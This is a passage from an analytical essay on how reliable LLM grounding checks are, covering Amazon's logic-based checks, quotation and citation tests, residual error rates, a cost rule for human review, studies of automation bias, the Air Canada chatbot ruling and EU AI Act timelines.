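Using a solver doesn't guarantee a good result. Logic-LM, an older method that also translates text into logic, accepted 7.7% of the bad answers and 20.2% of the valid ones, worse than the three judges on both counts. Some of the benefit of Amazon's method may come from writing out the rules rather than from the solver. When the judges received Amazon's extracted rules instead of the document, their false acceptance rate fell from 5.0% to 3.5%, and the share of valid answers they accepted fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. At a 5%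 base rate, their residual error would be about 0.73%.

The test also probably covered fewer answers than the published counts suggest. Those counts add up to 1,566 verdicts for each method, exactly three times 522. The 1,047 verdicts on valid answers and 519 on bad ones are also exactly three times 349 and 173. Bayless and colleagues don't mention repeated runs, but they probably ran every item three times. Repetition adds no new cases, so the logic-based check's 13 false acceptances may come from as few as five bad answers, and the judges' 26 from as few as nine. With so few cases, chance could explain much of the difference.

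### The "soundness" figure

Bayless and colleagues report that their check exceeds 99% "soundness", which they calculate as:

soundness = 1 − false acceptances / all cases

Of 1,566 verdicts, 13 were false acceptances, which gives a score of 99.2%. None of the other methods reached 99%. But a check that never returned "valid" would score 100%, whether it rejected every answer or was simply broken. The score also depends on how many of the answers are bad. If only 0.5% of a chatbot's answers were bad, a check that passed everything would score 99.5%.

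In words, they describe soundness as "the probability that content classified as valid is actually valid", which differs from the formula. That probability is the check's precision, which was 92.6% in this test, so about one in 14 of the answers it accepted was wrong.

Their defence of a strict check is reasonable. In a regulated business, a wrong approval can do far more harm than a wrong rejection, and staff can handle the rejected answers. They also choose between methods with high soundness by the share of valid answers each accepts. But a check that rejects 84% of valid answers leaves most of the work to staff.

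Amazon's advertising is harder to defend. AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). On ConditionalQA, the strict version recognised only 15.6% of the correct responses. Its overall accuracy was 42.7%, whereas accepting every answer would have scored 67%. "Up to" allows for better results elsewhere, but a customer who expected 99% of correct answers to pass would have seen most of them fail on this test.

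### Where errors can still enter

*Position* (2026) argues that only a formal verifier can certify answers to problems with strict constraints, and points out that even strong learned judges accept too many wrong answers to meet the paper's limit of less than 1%. The argument is persuasive for a mathematical theorem already stated formally. But a refund policy is written in English and must first be translated into logic. On ConditionalQA, a check with a sound solver still accepted 2.5% of the bad answers, and those mistakes must have come from translating the policy or the answer, or from faulty labels.

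AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that the solver's result is right if the translation into logic is right, but the translation "may contain errors" because language models produce it. For example, a staff policy may count service in months while an employee writes "2 years". Unless the variable's description includes an instruction to convert years to months, the models may set the wrong value or none.

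A solver can compare two formulas, but it can't compare a formula with an English sentence. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) therefore describes checking a translation's meaning as "an open challenge". Language models can attempt this check, but they can't formally guarantee the result. Models can also make errors when copying text. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tested a solver-based check of whether answers obey instructions. All 23 of its false acceptances happened because GPT-4.1 changed the answer while passing it to the checker.

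Amazon's confidence score measures only how many translations agree, not how likely they are to be right. Different models can make the same mistake, as the experiments with panels of judges showed.

Some content never reaches the solver. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check may return "valid". The check will probably list the fake note as untranslated, so the customer's software has to read that list as well as the verdict.

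Ambiguous rules are a different problem, because even a perfect translator would have to choose a meaning. Bayless and colleagues tested their check on Ryanair's refund policy, under which passengers "may be entitled for a refund" if departure is at least five hours late. The policy doesn't make clear whether this includes passengers who waited and then took the flight. The rule could become either of these:

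- If the delay is at least five hours, the passenger can have a refund.
- If the delay is at least five hours and the passenger did not travel, the passenger can have a refund.

Suppose a passenger flew after a six-hour delay and the chatbot promises a refund. The solver can prove the promise valid under the first rule but not under the second. Both results are logically correct, so someone with authority at the airline has to decide which rule it meant.

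Software can help find such rules. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translates the same requirement several times and uses a solver to look for a case where the versions differ. For the airline, that case would be the passenger who flew after six hours. If the difference persists, the original wording probably has more than one meaning.

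Exceptions can also go missing when a policy states them far from the main rule. Ryanair's policy begins by ruling out refunds for people who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and only later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. The software turned the opening statement into a rule without exceptions. When an answer correctly said that a passenger denied boarding was entitled to a refund, the check returned "impossible" and identified the two conflicting rules, so a person could repair them. If the software had missed the later rule, the check would have found no conflict, and the solver could have proved that the passenger was not entitled to a refund.

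### What human review adds

Repairing the Ryanair rules took several person-hours. Bayless and colleagues then tested the original and repaired versions on 62 examples:

| | Bad answers accepted | Valid answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before human review | 2 of 18 | 11 of 44 |
| After human review | 0 of 18 | 20 of 44 |

Review raised the share of valid answers accepted from 25% to 45%. The evidence on bad answers is weak because there were only 18 cases. None was accepted, but the false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 15% at the usual 95% confidence level. The reviewers also held back only about a third of the tests, so they may have used some of the others while making repairs.

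A company can use a reviewed policy to check every later answer, which spreads out the work of reviewing it, but long documents are hard to review. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces tools that automate some of the repairs. These tools may save work, but they can't determine what an airline meant by an ambiguous rule.

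### What a proof offers that a score does not

A judge's written explanation can be fluent but wrong, as both explanations of the park ticket were. When Amazon's check returns a "valid" result, it includes the translated premises and conclusion, and the rules that prove the conclusion. Anyone with the policy's rules can rerun the proof in another theorem prover without trusting Amazon's solver or the models that translated the answer, but they still have to compare the formulas with the English.

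A counterexample is even easier to check, because anyone with a calculator can confirm the price with 15 credits and see which amount the software taxed. The details can also expose mistakes in the rules. In the output that Bayless and colleagues print, the "final admission fee" with credits is $38.125 before tax, but the fee without them is $35.75 including tax. A reviewer who noticed this would want to know what the variable was supposed to mean.

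Counterexamples can also show a chatbot which condition it left out. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the logic-based check accepted rose from 10.8% to 43.9% after a language model revised the rejected ones up to three times. Most of the gain came from answers that had left out a condition. The same check was used to measure the improvement, so the figures don't show how many of the revised answers were right.

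Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average in the version that Bayless and colleagues tested, compared with under half a second for Google's grounding check. A wait of 5 seconds or more may be acceptable for a decision about a refund or a benefit, but it is long for ordinary conversation.

### Exact quotations

A quotation test needs much simpler software. The model attaches a quotation to each claim, and a program searches the source for those words. This catches any invented quotation, but a real one may still not support the claim. Suppose the insurer's chatbot answers that the policy covers physiotherapy and quotes "It covers physiotherapy". The quotation passes because those words are in the policy, but the sentence continues "if a doctor has referred the patient".

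Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often real quotations are enough to support a claim. They gave 14 models 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with the relevant sections, and asked for a short verbatim quotation after every clinical claim. A program checked the quotations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged whether they supported the claim, seeing only the question, the claim and the quotations. The last column also counts partly supported claims when DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections.

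| Model | Claims with a real quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | After a search of the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the program's test, but they fully supported little more than a third of the model's claims. When a quotation fell short, it usually covered only part of the claim. In one answer, the model advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation confirmed the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the week. Less often, a claim stated a recommendation more strongly than the source did or applied it to more patients.

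Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so each of its quotations had more to support. That explains only part of the gap, because Claude Opus 5's rate was also lower than GPT-5.4's among claims under 25 words (59% against 81%). The prompt's request for short quotations also contributed. When Zhang and colleagues asked for quotations that supported every point, the share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.6% for GPT-5-mini.

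The program's results are exact, but the support figures depend on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with two human annotators on about 90% of 70 sampled claims. Grok 4.3 was stricter: among the claims with a real quotation, it found full support for 30% of Claude Opus 5's and 64% of GPT-5.4's, while DeepSeek found it for 38% and 77%. The figures in the last column are even less certain, because DeepSeek chose the extra passages and the program confirmed only that they were real.

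Allowing small differences between a quotation and its source can weaken even the exact part of the test. Zhang and colleagues accepted quotations with an ellipsis if the pieces appeared in the source in the right order. A model could therefore replace the word "not" with an ellipsis and still pass. Most models used ellipses in few or none of their quotations, and an operator could forbid them.

### Citation identifiers

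Another exact test checks only a citation's label. Software gives each retrieved passage an identifier, the model cites those identifiers, and a program checks whether each cited identifier belongs to a passage in the context. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 185 legal questions in *GANDR*. An answer passed their lenient standard if a judge model found its conclusion correct. To pass the strict standard, it also needed at least one citation, and every citation had to match one of the retrieved passages.

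| System | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| GANDR, the researchers' own system | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| One model with a fixed answer layout | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| One model with a plain prompt | 57.3% | 38.4% |
| Two agents built with the CrewAI toolkit | 58.4% | 21.6% |

The CrewAI system reached nearly as many correct conclusions as the model with a fixed layout, but most of those answers failed the citation test. One agent often invented labels from the names of legal doctrines, and the other copied them into the answer. A grader who looked only at the conclusions would have missed the invented labels. Some failures were less serious. The model with the plain prompt often used the wrong kind of brackets, so the program couldn't read its citations.

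Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this test measures format and existence, "not support". If the search had retrieved *Byrd v. State*, the test would pass a citation to it for the Missouri camping law, even though the court struck down that law in the case. GANDR therefore has a language model audit each claim against the passage it cites. Among the claims that two law-trained annotators labeled the same way, the audit flagged 88% of those they questioned, and 80% of its flags matched their labels.

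The 88% is probably too high for ordinary use. Qian and colleagues sampled equal numbers of claims from each of the audit's four verdicts. Three of those verdicts count as flags, so the audit had flagged three quarters of the sample. If the audit approves most claims in practice, errors among the approved claims will make up a larger share of the total. The annotators were also collaborators on the project.

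GANDR releases any draft with the required layout, whatever the audit finds, and 98.6% of its runs ended with the first draft. In one example, the question was whether a marketing contract dealt with ownership of intellectual property. The answer included the claim that it did not, and cited a clause about sharing revenue. The clause was real, and the draft passed the layout test. The audit marked the claim as unsupported, but a reader would see this only by opening the audit. Quoting the clause would not have helped, because no single clause can show that a subject is missing from the whole contract.

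## When a grounding check is not enough for high-stakes use

Every kind of check described so far passes some bad answers. That may be tolerable in a search tool for a company's own staff. In high-stakes use, where one wrong answer can cause serious physical, legal or financial harm, there is a simple argument against relying on the check alone:

1. One ungrounded answer that passes can do serious harm.
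2. The share of passed answers that are ungrounded is too high for this use, or nobody knows what it is.
3. Nothing after the check catches the error.
4. The check therefore can't be the only safeguard.

The conclusion is hard to avoid if all three premises are true, but each of them is false in some settings.

### How much harm one error does

Most errors are probably minor, even in medicine. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries that two older OpenAI models wrote of 100 emergency visits. The models invented some details and left out some important ones, but on average each error had a low potential for harm.

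A system with a low average error rate can still make a few disastrous errors, and these don't necessarily look different from the harmless ones. Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, give an example from American law. A party to a lawsuit must preserve relevant documents until the case is resolved or the party no longer reasonably expects litigation. In the ungrounded version of the answer, the duty ends when the party "files a motion to dismiss", which is only a request to throw the case out. A client who shredded files on that advice could face penalties in a case that was still going on.

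The risk therefore varies between the answers of a single system. A hospital's chatbot may handle questions about both visiting hours and morphine, but only the morphine questions need the strictest safeguards.

### Whether the residual error is too high

Published tests in law and medicine don't show error rates low enough for unsupervised use, though the tests are getting old. Trautmann and colleagues, who work for Thomson Reuters, had GPT-4o make small changes to grounded legal answers and tested various checks on the results. The best check had a macro-F1 of 0.8, the average of its F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers. They suggest using such a check to trigger a manual review or a new answer.

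In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write false answers to medical questions and classed an answer as "hard" if it fooled all three filter models. The best detector had an F1 of only 0.625 on these. Supplying medical knowledge and letting the detector reply "not sure" improved the results, and an operator could send the "not sure" cases to a person.

Both test sets contain errors created for testing, and neither covers the leading models of late 2026. For a particular hospital or law firm, the error rate that remains after a grounding check is more likely to be unknown than known to be high. How low that rate must be depends on how much harm an error would cause and what it would cost to have someone look for it.

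### A rule for releasing answers without review

Suppose that r is the share of passed answers that contain a harmful error, L is the average loss from such an answer, and c is the cost of having a person review one answer. Releasing a passed answer without review costs r × L on average. Reviewing it costs c, and nothing more if the reviewer always finds and corrects the error. The operator should therefore release answers without review only if

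r × L < c, or equivalently r < c / L

If a review costs €5 and a wrong answer would lose €10,000, relying on the grounding check alone is worthwhile only if fewer than 0.05% of the answers that pass it are wrong, or one in 2,000. If a wrong answer would lose €100, the threshold rises to 5%.

The stricter limit is hard to meet and hard to demonstrate. A pass from the TRIVIA+ judge cuts the odds of an error to about a quarter, so a chatbot checked by it would need a base error rate of no more than about 0.2%. To show that the limit is met, by the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 6,000 randomly chosen passed answers without finding a harmful error. At €5 each, that would cost €30,000. For the 5% limit, 60 answers would be enough.

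The rule depends on several assumptions:

- **Reviewers find every error.** If they find only a share d, a review saves d × r × L, and the limit becomes c / (d × L). With reviewers who catch 40% of errors, it rises from 0.05% to 0.125%. The unreviewed answers are no safer at the higher limit. Review is just worth less, and the operator may do better to withhold the answer or have an expert write it.
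- **The error rate covers every harmful answer.** The residual error of a grounding check leaves out answers that are supported but outdated or incomplete. It also includes ungrounded answers that do no harm.
- **The loss covers everyone.** A company that counts only its own costs will release too much, because a patient or customer bears the rest.
- **Averages are what matter.** The rule treats one loss of €10 million like a thousand losses of €10,000, but a small firm might survive only the second.

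An operator should also apply the rule separately to each kind of question, because an average can hide a high error rate on rare kinds.

### What reviewers do when an answer has passed

If someone competent compares each passed answer with its source, the third premise is false, because that comparison is a later safeguard. But a pass may make that person less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people with this bias have overlooked problems that an automated system didn't flag, and a false acceptance is a problem of this kind.

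In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the reviewer's situation. They asked 162 members of the public to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation by an AI that had supposedly checked the answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

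| What participants saw | Time per correct judgment | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | About 40% | 2% |

People who read the AI's explanation were the fastest and missed more than half of the errors. Their overall accuracy was still 81%, compared with 86% for people who had the full article, because they seldom rejected a right answer. They were also as confident as everyone else. The three groups differed mainly on lists and summaries, and had similar results on short facts such as a location.

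A real grounding check might do less damage than the AI explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment. They prompted the AI to justify each answer, so it defended most of the wrong ones, although some of its explanations pointed out the error. Participants who saw the explanation also couldn't open the article, so the experiment shows what can happen when an AI's approval replaces the source. A busy reviewer might likewise accept a pass instead of reading the source.

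Experts can also be misled by advice that comes with a citation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they had a language model's advice. When they judged that a citation supported the advice, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%. Some physicians who already believed the advice may have rated its citations generously. The result is still worrying for anyone who plans to show doctors a "supported" label, because a grounding check passes wrong advice if its source really supports it.

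The largest effect was found in image reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' from 79.7% to 19.8%.

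Other studies found less. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those changes were from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence about single errors, since a physician could accept one wrong fact and still write an otherwise normal note.

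None of these experiments gave reviewers the flags and passes of an actual grounding check. Their results make it likely that a pass reduces scrutiny, but we can't use them to predict by how much.

### What a useful review costs

Reviewers who are short of time also leave errors in AI drafts. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians edited AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays, with only three minutes for each edit. Attending physicians thought the edited AI summaries still contained more invented content than the edited physician summaries, though it was typically not severe. The researchers acknowledge that the time limit may have caused the editors to miss more errors.

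Review becomes expensive when it takes more time. In a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 17 physicians either corrected AI drafts or wrote documents from scratch. Correcting a draft saved about a minute per discharge summary, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For referrals, correcting a draft took longer than writing from scratch. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians needed a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds just to read a simulated patient record. At €60 an hour, that reading costs about €7, so a €5 budget for reviewing a summary wouldn't cover it.

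Better presentation can make answers easier to check. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested summaries whose details linked back to the source documents. In this small pilot, physicians who frequently relied on the summaries reviewed records faster without losing accuracy. These results fit a distinction in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use such systems, between cues that make an answer easier to verify and cues that only make it look more authoritative. A link to the right paragraph is an example of the first kind, while a green tick is an example of the second.

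An operator can therefore show reviewers the relevant passages but hide the score, at least until they have decided. It can also slip answers with known errors into the queue and measure what share of them the reviewers catch. Using that share as d in the cost rule is better than assuming d is 1.

### The Air Canada ruling

Air Canada has had to pay for a wrong answer from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within a week of the first purchase, but Air Canada would not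 refund the difference.

In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which covered C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected both arguments. He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

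Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The chatbot may not have used a language model, and the tribunal's decision doesn't mention a grounding check. If a language model had written the reply with the bereavement page as its context, a working check should have flagged the reply. But even a perfect check would have passed the reply if a document the chatbot used had contained the wrong rule.

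The case does show that a link to the source is a poor last safeguard. Moffatt had the link and still lost money, because customers have no reason to distrust the answer they have just read. Rivers held Air Canada to a standard of reasonable care, not perfection. A company that had tested its chatbot and measured its errors would have some evidence of that care to show a tribunal, though this decision doesn't establish how much testing would be enough.

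### Imperfect tests and imperfect people

It seems unfair to hold software that checks text to a higher standard than medical tests, which doctors rely on every day even though they are imperfect. A cancer screening test that misses one case in ten can still save many lives, and doctors send most people with a negative result home. If hospitals refused to act on any test that sometimes fails, more patients would die.

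A grounding check for high-stakes use doesn't need to meet a higher standard than a medical screening test. Doctors can act on a negative result because researchers have measured the test's miss rate on similar patients, and because the disease is rare among the people screened, so few negatives are wrong. Screening programmes also repeat the test, and patients come back if symptoms appear. An operator could rely on a grounding check in the same way if they had measured how often answers that pass the check are wrong and had a way to find errors the check missed. A vendor's benchmark score doesn't provide that measurement or a way to find missed errors.

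The objection that human reviewers also make mistakes is harder to answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers who didn't know who had written what rated the AI's one-line summaries above physicians' for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. In the comparison that used simulated patient records, the AI's summaries were less likely to omit important information but scored slightly lower overall. If a checked AI makes fewer mistakes than the doctor who reviews it, the doctor could make the result worse, as the tumour-cell experts did when they abandoned correct judgments.

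This is a good reason to test the whole process instead of assuming that a human always improves it. But these studies compare AI drafts with human drafts, so they don't show that AI drafts are better without a reviewer. A reviewer can be useful without writing better summaries than the model, as long as they catch more mistakes than they introduce. A person who reads the source is more likely to do this than another language model that misses the same mistakes.

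An imperfect check can still prevent a great deal of harm. If 2% of 10,000 answers are ungrounded and each ungrounded answer causes a loss of €10,000, the expected loss without a check is €2 million. With the TRIVIA+ judge, 36 of the 200 ungrounded answers pass, and the expected loss falls to €360,000, provided that staff deal correctly with the flagged answers. A company that refused to use the check because it isn't perfect would forgo this €1.64 million reduction.

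By the same figures, reviewing the 6,994 answers that passed the check would cost about €35,000, at €5 each. Even if reviewers caught only 40% of the remaining errors, they would save about €144,000. The check's reduction in harm is therefore a reason to use it as one safeguard among several, but using it alone needs further justification.

One such justification is a measured rate of harmful errors below c / L, taken from a fresh sample of the system's own passed answers and measured again whenever the model or the documents change. Another is a trial showing that review doesn't reduce the errors, combined with evidence that users are better off with the system than without it. Whether they are better off depends on what other help they have. A hospital with a pharmacist on site can't use this argument, but a midwife in a remote clinic may have no specialist to call, and for her an answer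 with a 1% risk of error could be better than no answer.

### What European law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk AI system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act doesn't set a maximum error rate. The system's instructions for use must include its accuracy levels and the metrics behind them. *Recital 74* relates the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. Providers have some freedom in choosing the metric, and a figure like Amazon's 99% "soundness" shows how much better that choice can make a product look, so buyers will still have to ask for false acceptance and false rejection rates.

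The European Commission's *Article 14*, which contains the Act's rules on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The oversight measures must match the risk. The article does not require a person to approve every answer. It explicitly requires confirmation by at least two people only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions.

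Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias. The experiment by Irons and colleagues supports the point about design, since the display strongly affected how many errors people caught.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

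| Kind of high-risk system | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses. Annex I includes the law on medical devices. A system on the market before the date its rules apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

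The 2028 date would apply to software that recommends drug doses if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment before sale. Refund chatbots and office search tools normally fall outside the high-risk rules, but their operators may still be liable for wrong answers under other laws, as Air Canada was in Canada.

### Internal search, refunds and drug dosing

The cost rule gives very different limits for three uses of the same check. The costs and losses below are illustrative. The last column shows how many passed answers people would have to examine without finding a harmful error.

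| Use | Cost of review | Average loss per error | Limit for release without review | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search | €5 | €100 | 5% | 60 |
| Customer refunds | €5 | €800 | 0.6% | 480 |
| Drug dosing | €20 | €100,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 |

The TRIVIA+ judge would be good enough for internal search at a base rate of 10%, where its residual error is 2.7%. Employees can open the cited document, know the business well enough to notice some mistakes, and can usually undo actions they took because of a wrong answer. The check could be the only formal safeguard, as long as nobody uses the tool for decisions about safety or contracts.

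With refunds, the same judge would barely meet the limit at a base rate of 2% and clearly fail at 10%. Errors in the customer's favour tend to come to light because the customer asks for the money. But a customer who is wrongly told that no refund is due may give up, so complaints are a bad measure of wrongful refusals. A company could let the chatbot explain the general policy by itself and have staff approve refusals and large payments. Since the policy is a fixed set of rules, a logic-based check may also be worth preparing.

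For drug dosing, that judge would work only with a chatbot whose base rate was already about 0.08%, and reviewing 15,000 answers would cost €300,000. Even then, the check could pass an answer that gives the correct dose but omits a warning. A nurse might notice a dose that is a hundred times too high, but probably not one that is double the correct amount. A pharmacist should therefore compare each answer with the dosing guide before anyone acts on it, whatever the check returns. Where the guide answers the question in a single line of a table, the hospital can show the nurse that line instead of a generated answer.
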